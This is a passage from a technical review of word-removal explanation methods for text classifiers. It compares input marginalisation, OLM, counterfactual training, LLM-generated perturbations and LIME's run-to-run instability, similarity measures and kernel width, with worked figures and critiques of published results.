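- **An attention mask** leaves the word in the text but sets the attention it receives to zero, then rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.
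- **A predicted word** comes from a language model that reads the rest of the text. A method can use the most likely word or average over many.

Replacing the removed word with a predicted one keeps the sentence natural, but it also adds content. If the language model replaces "dull" with "brilliant", the change in the classifier's output reflects both the loss of "dull" and the addition of "brilliant".

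### Averaging over likely replacements

Input marginalisation deals with the added content by averaging over many replacements. A language model, usually BERT, gives each word w in its vocabulary a probability of appearing in the gap, and the classifier reads the text with w filled in. The output "without" word i is then

f(x without word i) = the sum over all w of p(w | the rest of the text) × f(x with w in position i)

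The score is the log-odds of f(x) minus the log-odds of this average, using logarithms to base 2. In the example about "great fun", the language model gives "a" a probability of 0.009 in place of the second comma, and the classifier's output with that replacement is 0.977. It gives "not" a probability of 0.002, which lowers the output to 0.457. If the comma itself has the remaining 0.989, the average output is 0.978 and the comma's score is 0.07, compared with 2.53 when the padding token replaces it.

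BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so summing over all of them is slow. Ignoring candidates with a probability below 0.00001 leaves 791 per position on average and hardly changes the scores. A 20-word review still needs about 16,000 queries, three times as many as LIME uses by default.

The scores also depend on the language model. After extra training on film reviews, BERT became better at predicting "film" and "movie" in such texts. The score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" in another from 0.631 to 0.321. The paper presents this as an improvement because neither word expresses an opinion. But the classifier had not changed, so at least one of the two scores for each word is a wrong measure of how much the classifier relied on it.

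Harbecke and Alt (2020) proposed nearly the same method, called OLM, in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*. OLM uses the same average but subtracts probabilities instead of log-odds, and it estimates the average from 100 sampled words per position.

The motivating example is a classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece." leaves "It's a .", which this classifier labels negative. But deleting almost any other word would have the same effect, so every word of a positive review gets a high score and every word of a negative review gets a score near zero. These scores reflect how the classifier treats grammar, so they don't show how it detects sentiment.

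OLM also measures something different from deletion, because it compares a word with the words that might have been there instead. In one example from the OLM paper, a classifier labels "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" negative. Deleting "forced" makes little difference, since "condescending" remains, but OLM gives "forced" a high score because some of the sampled replacements reverse the label. Replacing it with "warm" lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.0007, while "cold" leaves it at 1.

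The average correlation between OLM's scores and deletion scores was 0.60 on MNLI, 0.52 on SST-2 and 0.25 on CoLA. The low figure for CoLA makes sense because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, which is what a CoLA classifier learns to detect. Harbecke and Alt take the differences as a sign that likely replacements matter, but correlations can't show which scores are more faithful.

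### When the test removes words the same way

The evidence that input marginalisation is more faithful came from a deletion test that replaced the top-scored words with BERT's predictions. Pham and colleagues suspected that the test favoured the method because both used BERT to fill gaps. They repeated the test on BERT classifiers and added a second version that deletes the words instead of replacing them. They also compared the method with ordinary leave-one-out with deletion, which the original comparison had left out.

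Both tests remove the top-scored words one at a time, up to 20% of the text, and measure the area under the curve of the label's probability. Lower is better. These are the results for SST-2:

| How the test removes words | Input marginalisation | Padding token | Unknown token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| BERT's replacement | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |

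Deletion ranks first when the test deletes words and last when BERT replaces them, while input marginalisation does the reverse. On e-SNLI, each method also ranked first on the test that matched it. We can therefore use a deletion test to identify the best removal method only if we already know how the test should remove words.

Pham and colleagues then turned to retraining tests, which avoid some of this bias. For each scoring method, they removed the top-scored words from SST-2, trained five new classifiers on the result and averaged their accuracy. The original accuracy was 92.6%, and a larger fall is better:

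| Accuracy after removing | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 89.22 | 87.75 | 85.62 |
| Leave-one-out, deletion | 74.59 | 68.94 | 67.89 |
| Leave-one-out, input marginalisation | 76.22 | 70.07 | 66.54 |
| LIME, ordinary | 75.51 | 75.30 | 77.45 |
| LIME, BERT's replacements | 73.99 | 72.22 | 70.82 |

At 10%, deletion beats input marginalisation by 1.63 points (p = 0.037). The other five differences between the two methods are not statistically significant, including three from a version of the test in which BERT fills the gaps. With six comparisons, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The two methods are best regarded as tied, so the thousands of extra queries that input marginalisation needs don't appear to improve its results.

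Deletion also agreed better with human highlights than input marginalisation did. Its F1 score on SST was 0.534, against 0.519 for input marginalisation. On e-SNLI words that at least three annotators had marked, the scores were 0.521 and 0.457. The gap was widest on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions with texts of about 300 tokens, where the scores were 0.232 and 0.093. These scores measure only plausibility, but they remove one possible argument for input marginalisation, which needs more computation.

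Pham and colleagues simplified input marginalisation by averaging over BERT's ten most likely words instead of hundreds. The simplified scores had an average correlation of only 0.72 with the original ones. Both versions did about equally well on the two deletion tests, but the retraining and highlighting results apply only to the simplified version.

### Words that a language model can guess

The low agreement with human highlights has a partly mathematical explanation. One of the candidates in the average is the original word, and filling it back in changes nothing. If the language model gives the original word a probability of p, then

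f(x) − average output = (1 − p) × (f(x) − average output with the other candidates)

The second factor can't exceed 1, so the difference in probability can't exceed 1 − p. In the e-SNLI item about hot air balloons, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when it sees the rest of the text, so OLM would give "hot" a score of at most 0.0003, even if the classifier's decision depended entirely on that word.

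Input marginalisation uses log-odds, which loosen this limit when the classifier is nearly certain, but only slightly for a word this predictable. If the classifier's output is 0.999, the highest possible score for "hot" is 0.38. A fall in the output from 0.999 to 0.5 would give a score of about 10.

Highly predictable words are common. BERT's top prediction was the original word 49% of the time on SST, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, and its average probability when correct was above 0.8. Many of the words people highlighted were just as predictable.

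Pham and colleagues randomised the weights of the classifier's final layer to check whether the scores reflect the classifier. A faithful method should then give very different scores. On SST-2, 71% of the deletion scores changed sign, compared with 62% for input marginalisation, and the deletion scores also changed more in size. The input marginalisation scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three randomisations.

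This casts doubt on some of the original evidence that input marginalisation is accurate. Words labelled neutral in SST-2 had an average score of 0.053 with this method, against 0.175 with the padding token. But neutral words such as "the" and "of" are often easy to guess, so input marginalisation would give many of them low scores whether or not the classifier used them.

The classifier may rely on the word "hot" without being able to infer it from "balloons", and a score near zero would hide that reliance. One can still argue that a predictable word should get no credit, because it adds little information to the rest of the sentence.

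### One missing word and half a text

Pham and colleagues measured how many percentage points of accuracy their classifiers lost on each kind of altered text:

| Alteration | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| LIME's copies | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Deleting one token does little damage to a text, so a natural replacement can't help much. LIME's copies are far more damaged, and BERT's replacements helped there. Pham and colleagues filled every gap in a copy with BERT's most likely word, using 1,000 copies per text. In all nine retraining comparisons (three ways of altering the texts, each at 10%, 20% and 30%), this version of LIME lowered accuracy more than the ordinary one. But it agreed slightly less well with human highlights, with an F1 score of 0.557 against 0.568.

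The size of the improvement is uncertain. With ordinary LIME, the retrained classifiers were more accurate when 30% of the words were removed (77.5%) than when 10% were (75.5%). Removing information can't make a task easier, so the gaps may reveal the label, which is a known weakness of retraining tests. That would exaggerate the advantage of BERT's replacements at 30%.

In the same SST-2 results, leave-one-out with deletion beat ordinary LIME at all three levels, both when the test deleted words and when BERT replaced them, although LIME used about 50 times as many queries. It won three of the six comparisons with LIME using BERT's replacements and lost the other three. Pham and colleagues don't draw these comparisons.

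The accuracy figures are only a rough measure of damage. Removing words to make LIME's copies takes out half the evidence as well as disrupting the grammar, so even a perfect reader would misjudge some of them. Deleting one word can also distort the probability without changing the label, which leaves accuracy unaffected. For example, deleting the comma in the "great fun" example lowered the probability by 0.089, enough to mislead someone reading the scores.

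### Training the classifier on incomplete texts

Researchers can train the classifier on incomplete texts instead of making the altered texts more natural. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) recommend this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, but reject the usual reason for it.

The usual objection to removing words is that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the text was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained classifier the result is unambiguous, because the word was removed and the output changed, and a classifier that handled gaps better would be a different classifier.

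Their own objection is that people assume a score reflects what the classifier learned from its data, when it may not. If the training texts never contained a mask token, the data did not determine how the classifier responds to one. The response and the scores then depend heavily on the random starting weights and training settings.

They illustrate this with a classifier whose inputs are single words. Removing the only word leaves just the mask token, so every score is f(word) − f(mask). Suppose the classifier gives "excellent" 0.95 and "film" 0.60 for "positive". If f(mask) is 0.50, the scores are 0.45 and 0.10. If a different random start produces an f(mask) of 0.90, the scores become 0.05 and −0.30. The classifier's outputs for both words are unchanged, but "film" now appears to count against the label.

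Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods by training BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on SNLI and SST-2, ten of each, and removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Accuracy stayed highest with the mask token and the attention mask. With BERT on SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. With RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask. Replacements from a language model gave the lowest accuracy, regularly more than 10 points below the best method.

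The last result is weaker evidence against the language model's replacements than it seems. According to the paper's supplement, the other methods got a majority vote over ten random masks for each text, while the language model's replacements got only one mask because they were slow. The ten masks hide different words, so together they reveal much more of the text than one mask does. Low accuracy can also result from either a strange text or a natural one with a new meaning. For example, if BERT turns "the film was dull" into "the film was great", the classifier should change its answer.

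The proposed remedy, counterfactual training, adds a second copy of each training text with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. An uninformative fragment such as "the" appears under every label, so the classifier should learn to make low-confidence predictions for it. Across six datasets, this training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points. On incomplete texts, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods.

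Counterfactual training also changed the results of deletion tests. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept the set that best preserved the prediction. With ordinary classifiers, the best sets had a sufficiency of −1.5 points, meaning the classifier was slightly more confident in its prediction when it saw only those words than when it saw the whole text. This resembles what Feng and colleagues found. After counterfactual training, sufficiency was +15.4 points, so it had become harder to find a few words that kept the classifier confident.

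LIME's comprehensiveness fell by 7 to 16 points on all six datasets. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the original scores. This is plausible, but the drop could also have occurred because training on fragments taught the classifier to use more of the evidence in a text. Removing the top-scored words would then affect its prediction less, even if the explanation were equally good.

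On short SST-2 sentences, an exhaustive search over every possible choice of words found the highest achievable comprehensiveness. For ordinary classifiers, LIME scored 52.4 out of a possible 56.3, using the attention mask to remove words. After counterfactual training, it scored 45.8 out of a possible 49.3. Both LIME's score and the best possible score fell by about 7 points, but LIME stayed about equally close to the optimum.

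Hase and colleagues, among others, had argued that explanations need natural texts. Pham and colleagues say their results call this into question, but the two sets of experiments mostly cover different conditions. Deleting a single word changes a text only slightly, while Hase and colleagues removed at least a fifth of each text. A small loss of accuracy also doesn't answer Hase and colleagues' main objection, since the random starting weights could still affect the scores. Counterfactual training is a reasonable choice for someone about to train a classifier they want to explain later. It can't help explain a classifier that is already in use, because it produces a new one.

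### Copies written by large language models

Recent versions of LIME use large language models to write the altered texts. In *LLiMe* (2025), Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues object that LIME's altered copies contain only words from the original text and may not include examples of every label. Their method uses a language model to write similar texts with a wider vocabulary, guided by the classifier so that all labels appear. It also returns the edits that would most affect the prediction. This addresses a limitation of ordinary LIME, which can't show the effect of adding a word.

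Mihaila and colleagues argue that free rewriting makes the scores hard to interpret. A paraphrase may change the syntax, tone and vocabulary at once, and a linear model can't separate their effects on the output. Their LIME-LLM writes one text for each mask, filling only the gaps and keeping the unmasked words as they are. It uses 20 such texts per explanation. The language model writes half of them to preserve the predicted label and half to reverse it.

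The second half introduces some circularity. The method deliberately masks words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and has the language model replace them with words that favour another label. If the label changes, the linear model attributes the change to the masked words. Sentiment words therefore score highly partly because of how the texts were chosen. Twenty texts may also be too few to correct a bad initial guess about which words matter.

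The evaluation can't show this, because it measures only plausibility, meaning agreement with human highlights. Mihaila and colleagues also developed their prompts using highlights that a language model had generated to imitate human ones. According to the main part of the paper, two people independently labelled the SST-2 and CoLA test texts, but according to the appendix, two people checked highlights generated by a language model. If the appendix is right, the test may favour a method that relies on a similar model.

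These are the ROC-AUC results, where 0.5 is chance and each dataset contributes 50 texts. HateXplain contains social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal:

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The paper attributes LIME's result on CoLA to broken sentences that "provide no signal", but scores with no signal would give about 0.5. Partition SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, also by removing words, stayed slightly above chance on all three datasets.

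The more likely cause is still that LIME was explaining its default label, which would reverse the signs on CoLA. The same mistake would affect HateXplain, where the default label is "normal" in the standard numbering but every test post was hateful or offensive. The paper doesn't report how it treated negative scores. Results this far below chance suggest that it ranked words by signed scores, because reversing the signs wouldn't change a ranking by absolute size.

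Reversing every sign changes a ROC-AUC of a to 1 − a. If this happened, LIME's correct figures would be about 0.75 on CoLA and 0.66 on HateXplain, both better than LIME-LLM's. This calculation can't correct the SST-2 figure, because only half of those texts would have the wrong sign.

The stated kernel width of 0.75 is also a problem, because the LIME documentation gives that number only in the default for tabular data, where the package multiplies it by the square root of the number of columns. If Mihaila and colleagues really used 0.75 for text, the ridge penalty would have shrunk the scores for a 20-word sentence to about 4% of their leave-one-out values and made the ranking noisier, but it wouldn't have systematically pushed highlighted words to the bottom.

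LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked the rewriting. Its score of 0.480 is therefore uncertain and may be based on only about seven texts. LLiMe took 11 hours to process the 150 test texts, compared with 58 minutes for LIME-LLM.

LIME-LLM's scores depend on which language model fills the gaps. With the same classifier and test texts, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 lowered its score on SST-2 from 0.681 to 0.578.

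## Repeated runs, changed settings and reworded texts

LIME gives slightly different scores each time it runs on the same text, because each run makes copies of the text with different random subsets of the words removed. According to *Green LIME* (2025), this instability is the most frequent criticism of the method. Researchers also use "instability" for changes in the scores caused by a different setting, such as the kernel width, or by a slight rewording of the text. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, groups all of these together and points out that a user can't tell which of them changed an explanation. Separating the causes is useful because only the randomness between runs goes away when LIME uses more copies.

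Leave-one-out has no random step, so a second run gives identical scores if the classifier always returns the same output for the same text. The scores can still differ if the removal method changes or the text is reworded.

### New random copies of the same text

In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) measured how much LIME's explanations vary when the text and the classifier stay the same. They trained DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets, and compared explanations based on 1,000 to 7,000 altered copies of the text with one based on the default 5,000.

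| Texts | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity to the default | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, classified for gender bias | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Descriptions of symptoms, with 21 possible diagnoses | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

These averages mix two effects, since each comparison changes both the number of copies and the random draw. On film reviews, small changes in the number of copies made a large difference below about 4,000 copies and a smaller one above that. In a separate test, Burger and colleagues re-ran LIME on film reviews with 4,500 copies each time. The second run kept 82% to 83% of the top five words, depending on the classifier.

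They used eli5's *TextExplainer*, so the exact figures may not apply to the LIME package. For the package, a rough calculation gives the size of the noise. Let e be the typical gap between the surrogate's prediction and the classifier's output, and n the number of copies. At the default kernel width, with many more copies than words, the standard error of a score is about

2.9 × e / √n

If e is 0.2, the standard error is 0.057 with 100 copies, 0.018 with 1,000 and 0.008 with 5,000. Using ten times as many copies divides the standard error by about three.

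The formula may also explain why results are worse for long reviews. A longer text usually spreads the prediction over more words, so each word's score is smaller, while the noise hardly changes. Small scores lie close together, so a little noise can reorder them. When e is 0.2, LIME needs about 6,500 copies to tell apart two words whose scores differ by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.01 on the difference.

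Noise also depends on the classifier. If the classifier adds up a fixed amount for each word, the surrogate fits perfectly (e is zero) and every run gives the same scores, apart from the small effect of the ridge penalty. Gruber found a similar pattern for tabular data in *LIME and Sampling*. Over 100 repeated runs on house-price data, LIME's scores varied far less for a linear regression than for a decision tree.

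Very long documents need many more copies than the default. If a document has 1,000 distinct words, 5,000 copies provide only five for each coefficient. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025), LIME explanations of pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens changed from run to run with 5,000 copies. After re-running LIME on hundreds of reports, the researchers judged that repeatable explanations needed close to 50,000 copies, which raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes.

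*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which applies LIME to document images, runs LIME several times with everything except the random draw fixed, including the number of copies. It calculates Spearman's rank correlation between the scores from every pair of runs and averages the correlations. Ten runs give 45 pairs. The same procedure works for text and avoids treating one noisy run as the reference.

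### Measuring the similarity of two explanations

A figure such as 82% depends on the similarity measure. Burger and colleagues chose rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to changes near the top of the list, because most users read only the first few words. They don't state whether they used it for the percentages in the table above.

RBO compares the first word of each list, then the first two words, then the first three, and so on. Let Aᵢ be the share of words that the two top-i lists have in common. For lists of d words,

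RBO = pᵈ × A_d + ((1 − p)/p) × (p × A₁ + p² × A₂ + … + pᵈ × A_d)

The setting p lies between 0 and 1, and lower values put more weight on the top of the list. Identical lists score 1, and lists with no words in common score 0.

Suppose one run ranks the words of a complaint "broken", "refund", "late", and the next run ranks them "refund", "broken", "late". The top words differ, so A₁ is 0, but A₂ and A₃ are both 1. With p at 0.5, RBO is 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.5. If the second run had swapped the last two words instead, RBO would be 0.875. Other measures treat the two swaps alike:

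| Measure | First two words swapped | Last two words swapped |
|---|---|---|
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.955 |
| Jaccard index (shared words divided by all words in either list) | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman's footrule (based on how far each word moves) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Share of positions with the same word | 0.333 | 0.333 |

RBO values also depend on p, which Burger and colleagues set to 0.75 for film reviews, 0.49 for symptom descriptions and 0.32 for tweets, so that most of the weight fell on the top five, three and two words respectively. If the percentages in the first table are RBO values, they aren't on the same scale, and part of the gap between tweets and film reviews may come from the different values of p.

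A follow-up, *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024), applied nine similarity measures to a single pair of explanations. One explanation was for a patient's description of heartburn, and the other was for the same text with "lot" changed to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". "Heartburn" stayed at the top of the list. The similarity ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 depending on the measure, with rank-biased overlap (RBO) between 0.69 and 0.75.

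The 0.10 comes from a measure that the paper calls Kendall's tau. The usual version counts the pairs of words whose order has reversed, but the printed formula counts the positions that hold a different word. If the last word of a ten-word list moves to the top and the rest keep their order, every position changes, so the printed formula gives a similarity of 0. The usual version would give 0.80, because 9 of the 45 pairs have reversed. With the printed formula, ordinary variation between runs can therefore look like a complete change of explanation.

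### Kernel width

Sampling more copies doesn't remove the differences between kernel widths, because LIME's scores converge to different values at different widths. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the score of the word "came" against the width. It was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so the word appears to count against the label at the narrower width and towards it at the default of 0.25.

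An invented rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a long complaint contains the words "never arrived", and the classifier gives a probability for "satisfied". When "never" is present, adding "arrived" lowers that probability by 0.10. When "never" is missing, adding "arrived" raises it by 0.30. LIME averages the two effects according to how often "never" is present in the copies that determine the score:

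| Method | Weight on copies with "never" | Score of "arrived" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 100% | −0.10 |
| LIME, width 0.1 | 80% | −0.02 |
| LIME, width 0.25 | 63% | +0.05 |
| LIME, very wide kernel | 50% | +0.10 |

All four scores describe this classifier correctly, but they average over different sets of texts. If the user wants to know what "arrived" contributes to this complaint as written, the negative scores are the useful ones.

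Mardaoui and Garreau consider the default width unsatisfactory in many respects, but a replacement is hard to choose. Nobody has correct scores for a trained network to tune the width against. Choosing the width at which the surrogate fits best doesn't help either, because a surrogate usually fits better when there is less variation to fit. For example, the very narrow kernels that reproduce leave-one-out fit perfectly. A sensible precaution is to compute the scores at several widths and treat any word whose score changes sign as unresolved.

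### Slightly reworded texts

If two texts mean the same and the classifier gives them the same label, a user would expect similar explanations. Burger and colleagues tested this in a 2023 paper by replacing a few words with near-synonyms. They avoided the words that LIME ranked highest, since replacing those would obviously change the explanation. In one symptom description, "gets worse" became "becomes worse" and "regularly" became "consistently". The diagnosis stayed the same, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking.

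Their experiments also include plain re-runs of LIME on the original text, which show how much would have changed anyway. The ranges cover the three classifiers:

| Texts | Top words compared | Kept on a plain re-run | Kept after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 82–83% | 72–75% |
| Symptom descriptions | 3 | 76–88% | 67–74% |
| Tweets | 2 | 87–93% | 71–78% |

When a film review is explained again without any changes, the explanation loses about two-thirds as many words as it does after rewording. The rewording itself matters more for tweets, partly because the rules allowed at least three words to be replaced in any text, and three words are more than a quarter of an average tweet.

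These results describe unfavourable cases, because the researchers kept the rewordings that changed the explanation most. The rewordings also made the texts less natural. For symptom descriptions, perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 12 to between 39 and 49. In one example from the 2024 paper, a patient's "pain relievers" became "agony relievers" that "don't appears to aiding much". An explanation can reasonably change when the text becomes this strange.

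Another example in that paper changes only one word. In a short post, someone who loves dogs wishes their own were more helpful "while i play tennis". Changing "play" to "toy" moved "tennis" from seventh place, with a score of 0.04, to first, with a score of 3.04. RBO fell to 0.289. "Toy tennis" isn't a paraphrase of "play tennis", and the classifier may really have treated "tennis" differently, so the large change in the explanation isn't necessarily a failure of LIME.

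The share of texts on which rewording appears to succeed depends heavily on the similarity measure. When the 2024 paper counted a similarity of 50% or less as a success, rewording succeeded on 98% of symptom descriptions by the Jaccard index, 24% by RBO with p at 0.5, and 8% by RBO with p at 0.9. The texts and the classifier were the same for each measure, but the rewordings differed because replacements were chosen using the measure being tested.

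Part of the problem is that replacing a word automatically removes it from the explanation and introduces a new one. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) therefore gave partial credit when a replacement was similar in meaning to the original. This cut the success rate from 98% to 8% under Jaccard and from 92% to zero under Spearman's footrule. Under RBO with p at 0.5, the rate stayed at 24%. Most of the instability measured with Jaccard and Spearman's footrule came from counting synonyms as unrelated words.

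### The dispute over 500 copies

In an earlier experiment, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested LIME and Integrated Gradients on reworded film reviews and news articles. Their paper, *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, reports that the rank correlation between the old and new scores drops by over 20% when less than 10% of the words change. The experiment did not include repeated runs on unchanged texts for comparison.

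Burger and colleagues object that Sinha and colleagues allowed changes to the most important words and used only 500 copies per explanation, which exaggerates LIME's instability. Using so few copies almost certainly does exaggerate it, since noise at 500 copies is about three times as large as at 5,000. But Burger and colleagues' tests start at 1,000 copies, so they didn't measure by how much.

Sinha and colleagues' results allow a partial check, because Integrated Gradients draws no random copies. These are the rank correlations for news articles with up to 10% of the words changed. "Selected" rewordings are the ones that changed the scores most, and "random" ones were chosen arbitrarily from the permitted replacements. The third classifier is a BERT model given extra training to resist misleading rewordings.

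| Classifier | LIME, random | LIME, selected | Integrated Gradients, random | Integrated Gradients, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| RoBERTa | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| BERT with extra training | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

LIME's correlations are well below 1 even for random rewordings, and selecting the worst rewordings lowers them by only 0.02 to 0.06. That fits the objection that much of the drop is sampling noise. But noise can't explain all of it, because the scores from Integrated Gradients change too, and on the BERT model with extra training they change more than LIME's.

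The figures for LIME on film reviews are less reliable, because the paper gives the same numbers in its table of rank correlations and its table of shared top words. At least one set must be wrong.

### Whether the classifier or the method is to blame

When a rewording changes an explanation, the classifier may have started relying on different words, or the explanation method may have been too sensitive to a small change in the output. In *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) tried to separate these possibilities by adding noise either to the word vectors, so that it passed through the classifier, or directly to the output probabilities, bypassing the classifier.

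Tang and colleagues tested LIME and two ways of estimating Shapley values on a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, using four datasets. The more noise they added to the word vectors, the more the ranking of the words changed. Noise in the output probabilities left the rankings and the top five words unchanged at every level. They conclude that the classifier is the more likely source of unstable explanations.

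The second result may come from how they added the noise. Their formula adds one random number to each label's probability, the same number for every altered copy, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a classifier has two labels and the noise is 0.1 for both. Every probability p then becomes (p + 0.1)/1.2, so every difference between two copies shrinks by the same factor. LIME's scores shrink by that factor too, apart from the effect of any penalty, and their order stays the same. This holds for any noise shared by all copies, as long as the rescaling factor is positive, so even a very unstable method would appear stable in this test.

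The strength of the noise makes this reading more likely. At the highest level, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range of a probability, and LIME used only 200 copies. If each copy had received its own noise of that size, the standard error of a score would have been about 0.2, enough to scramble most rankings.

Tang and colleagues also ran a simulation to measure how much LIME's linear fit amplifies small errors in the outputs. For texts of 20 to 40 words, the amplification was mostly well below the usual threshold for concern. This is some evidence that the fit itself is numerically stable. However, the simulation weighted each copy by its distance from the original, so the most damaged copies counted most, and it didn't test the effect of drawing different copies in a new run.

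A better test would compare leave-one-out scores before and after rewording. Leave-one-out has no sampling noise, so any change in its scores must come from how the classifier responds to the two texts and the versions of them with one word removed. If LIME's scores change much more than the leave-one-out scores do, they should be recomputed with more sampled copies before the difference is attributed to the classifier.

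### Making LIME more stable

The simplest way to reduce the noise is to use more copies. Someone who has already run LIME ten times with 5,000 copies each can fit one surrogate to all 50,000, which cuts the noise by a factor of about three without further queries. The ten separate runs still show how much each score varies.

Several methods try to use queries more carefully. S-LIME, which Zhengze Zhou, Giles Hooker and Fei Wang introduced in 2021, selects words one at a time. Before accepting a word, it tests statistically whether another random sample would probably lead to the same choice, and draws more copies if the result is unclear. It can therefore stop early on easy explanations, but takes longer when several words are closely matched.

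BayesLIME, by Dylan Slack and colleagues, replaces the ordinary linear fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each score. Users can judge from the width of the ranges whether two words' scores really differ. The method can also estimate how many more copies are needed to narrow a range to a chosen width. BayLIME, by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, also uses a Bayesian fit but starts from prior beliefs about the scores, which can come from another explanation method. With few copies, the scores stay close to the prior and so vary less between runs. If the prior is wrong, the scores will be wrong in the same way on every run. The original experiments with both methods used tables and images, so they give little direct evidence about text.

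In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) attribute LIME's instability on images to the weights of the altered copies. They describe LIME as removing each region of an image with a probability of one half. With 20 regions and a kernel width of 0.25, a copy missing one region has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy missing half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only one copy in 50,000 is missing fewer than two regions. Almost all the copies therefore have practically no effect on the scores, and the ridge penalty pulls the scores towards zero. In one of their examples, the Jaccard index between two runs of 16,384 copies each was below 0.4.

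One version of GLIME builds the weights into the sampling by drawing lightly altered copies more often and then counting all copies equally. Its scores converge to LIME's, but it needs far fewer copies when most of LIME's weights are tiny.

The gain should be smaller for text, because LIME's default weight for a copy missing half its words is about 0.5. By the same rough calculation, sampling in proportion to the weights would save about a quarter of the copies at the default width and about 60% at a width of 0.1.

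DLIME replaces the random copies with a procedure based on clustering, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025). Tan and colleagues describe it as fitting the surrogate to existing training examples. Repeated runs then agree, but the surrogate no longer measures the effect of removing words from the text being explained.

Fixing the random seed is even easier and makes every run of LIME identical, but it doesn't reduce the error in the scores, because each run repeats the same random draw. Repeatable scores can still be misleading, as when leave-one-out gives "broken" and "refund" zeros on every run under the OR rule.

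Using more copies removes the sampling error, but LIME's scores still include any odd responses the classifier gives to texts with missing words. Widening the kernel can also make runs agree while making the explanation less accurate. Gruber used LIME to explain a wave-shaped function at a single point, and two runs gave completely different lines. With a wider kernel the two lines became similar, but they described the function over a much broader range instead of near that point.

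## Building scores for groups of words

Scores for single words don't measure the words' combined effect, and neither does their sum. The leave-one-out scores of "broken" and "refund" add up to 0 under the OR rule, where either word is enough, and to 2 under the AND rule, where both are needed. But removing both words lowers the output by 1 under either rule.

### Scoring a whole cluster at once

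A word cluster is a group of words in one text, adjacent or not, that gets a single score. For leave-one-out, the extension is simple. Remove all the words of cluster c together and take the difference:

score of c = f(x) − f(x without c)

The pair "broken" and "refund" then scores 1 under both rules. AttriBoT scores sentences and paragraphs in the same way.

LIME can score a cluster of words by giving the whole cluster a single entry in the mask. Each copy of the text then keeps all of the cluster's words or none of them, and the surrogate's coefficient for that entry is the cluster's score. If "broken" and "refund" share an entry, each toy rule depends only on that entry, so LIME's score for the pair approaches 1. When the two words are scored separately, their scores don't add up to 1 under either rule.

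Grouping words also affects how LIME weights the perturbed texts. LIME measures how much of a text is missing by counting entries in the mask, so removing a ten-word group counts no more than removing a single word. Anyone who groups words has to decide whether to keep that weighting or count the removed words instead.

The surrogate can instead keep a switch for each word and add a term for the two words being present together:

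prediction = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₁₂z₁z₂

This model fits both toy rules exactly. Under AND, β₁₂ is 1 and the other coefficients are 0. Under OR, β₁ and β₂ are 1 and β₁₂ is −1. *Can I trust you more?* (2018) extends LIME in a similar way, starting from the ordinary linear surrogate and adding interactions level by level. It can give a group a single score by merging the interaction with the contributions of the words involved. In the toy example, the pair's score is again 1 under both rules.

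### The interaction score

An interaction score measures how much the effect of removing one word depends on whether another is there. With word j present, removing word i lowers the output by f(x) − f(x without i). With j already missing, removing i lowers it by f(x without j) − f(x without both). Subtracting the second drop from the first gives

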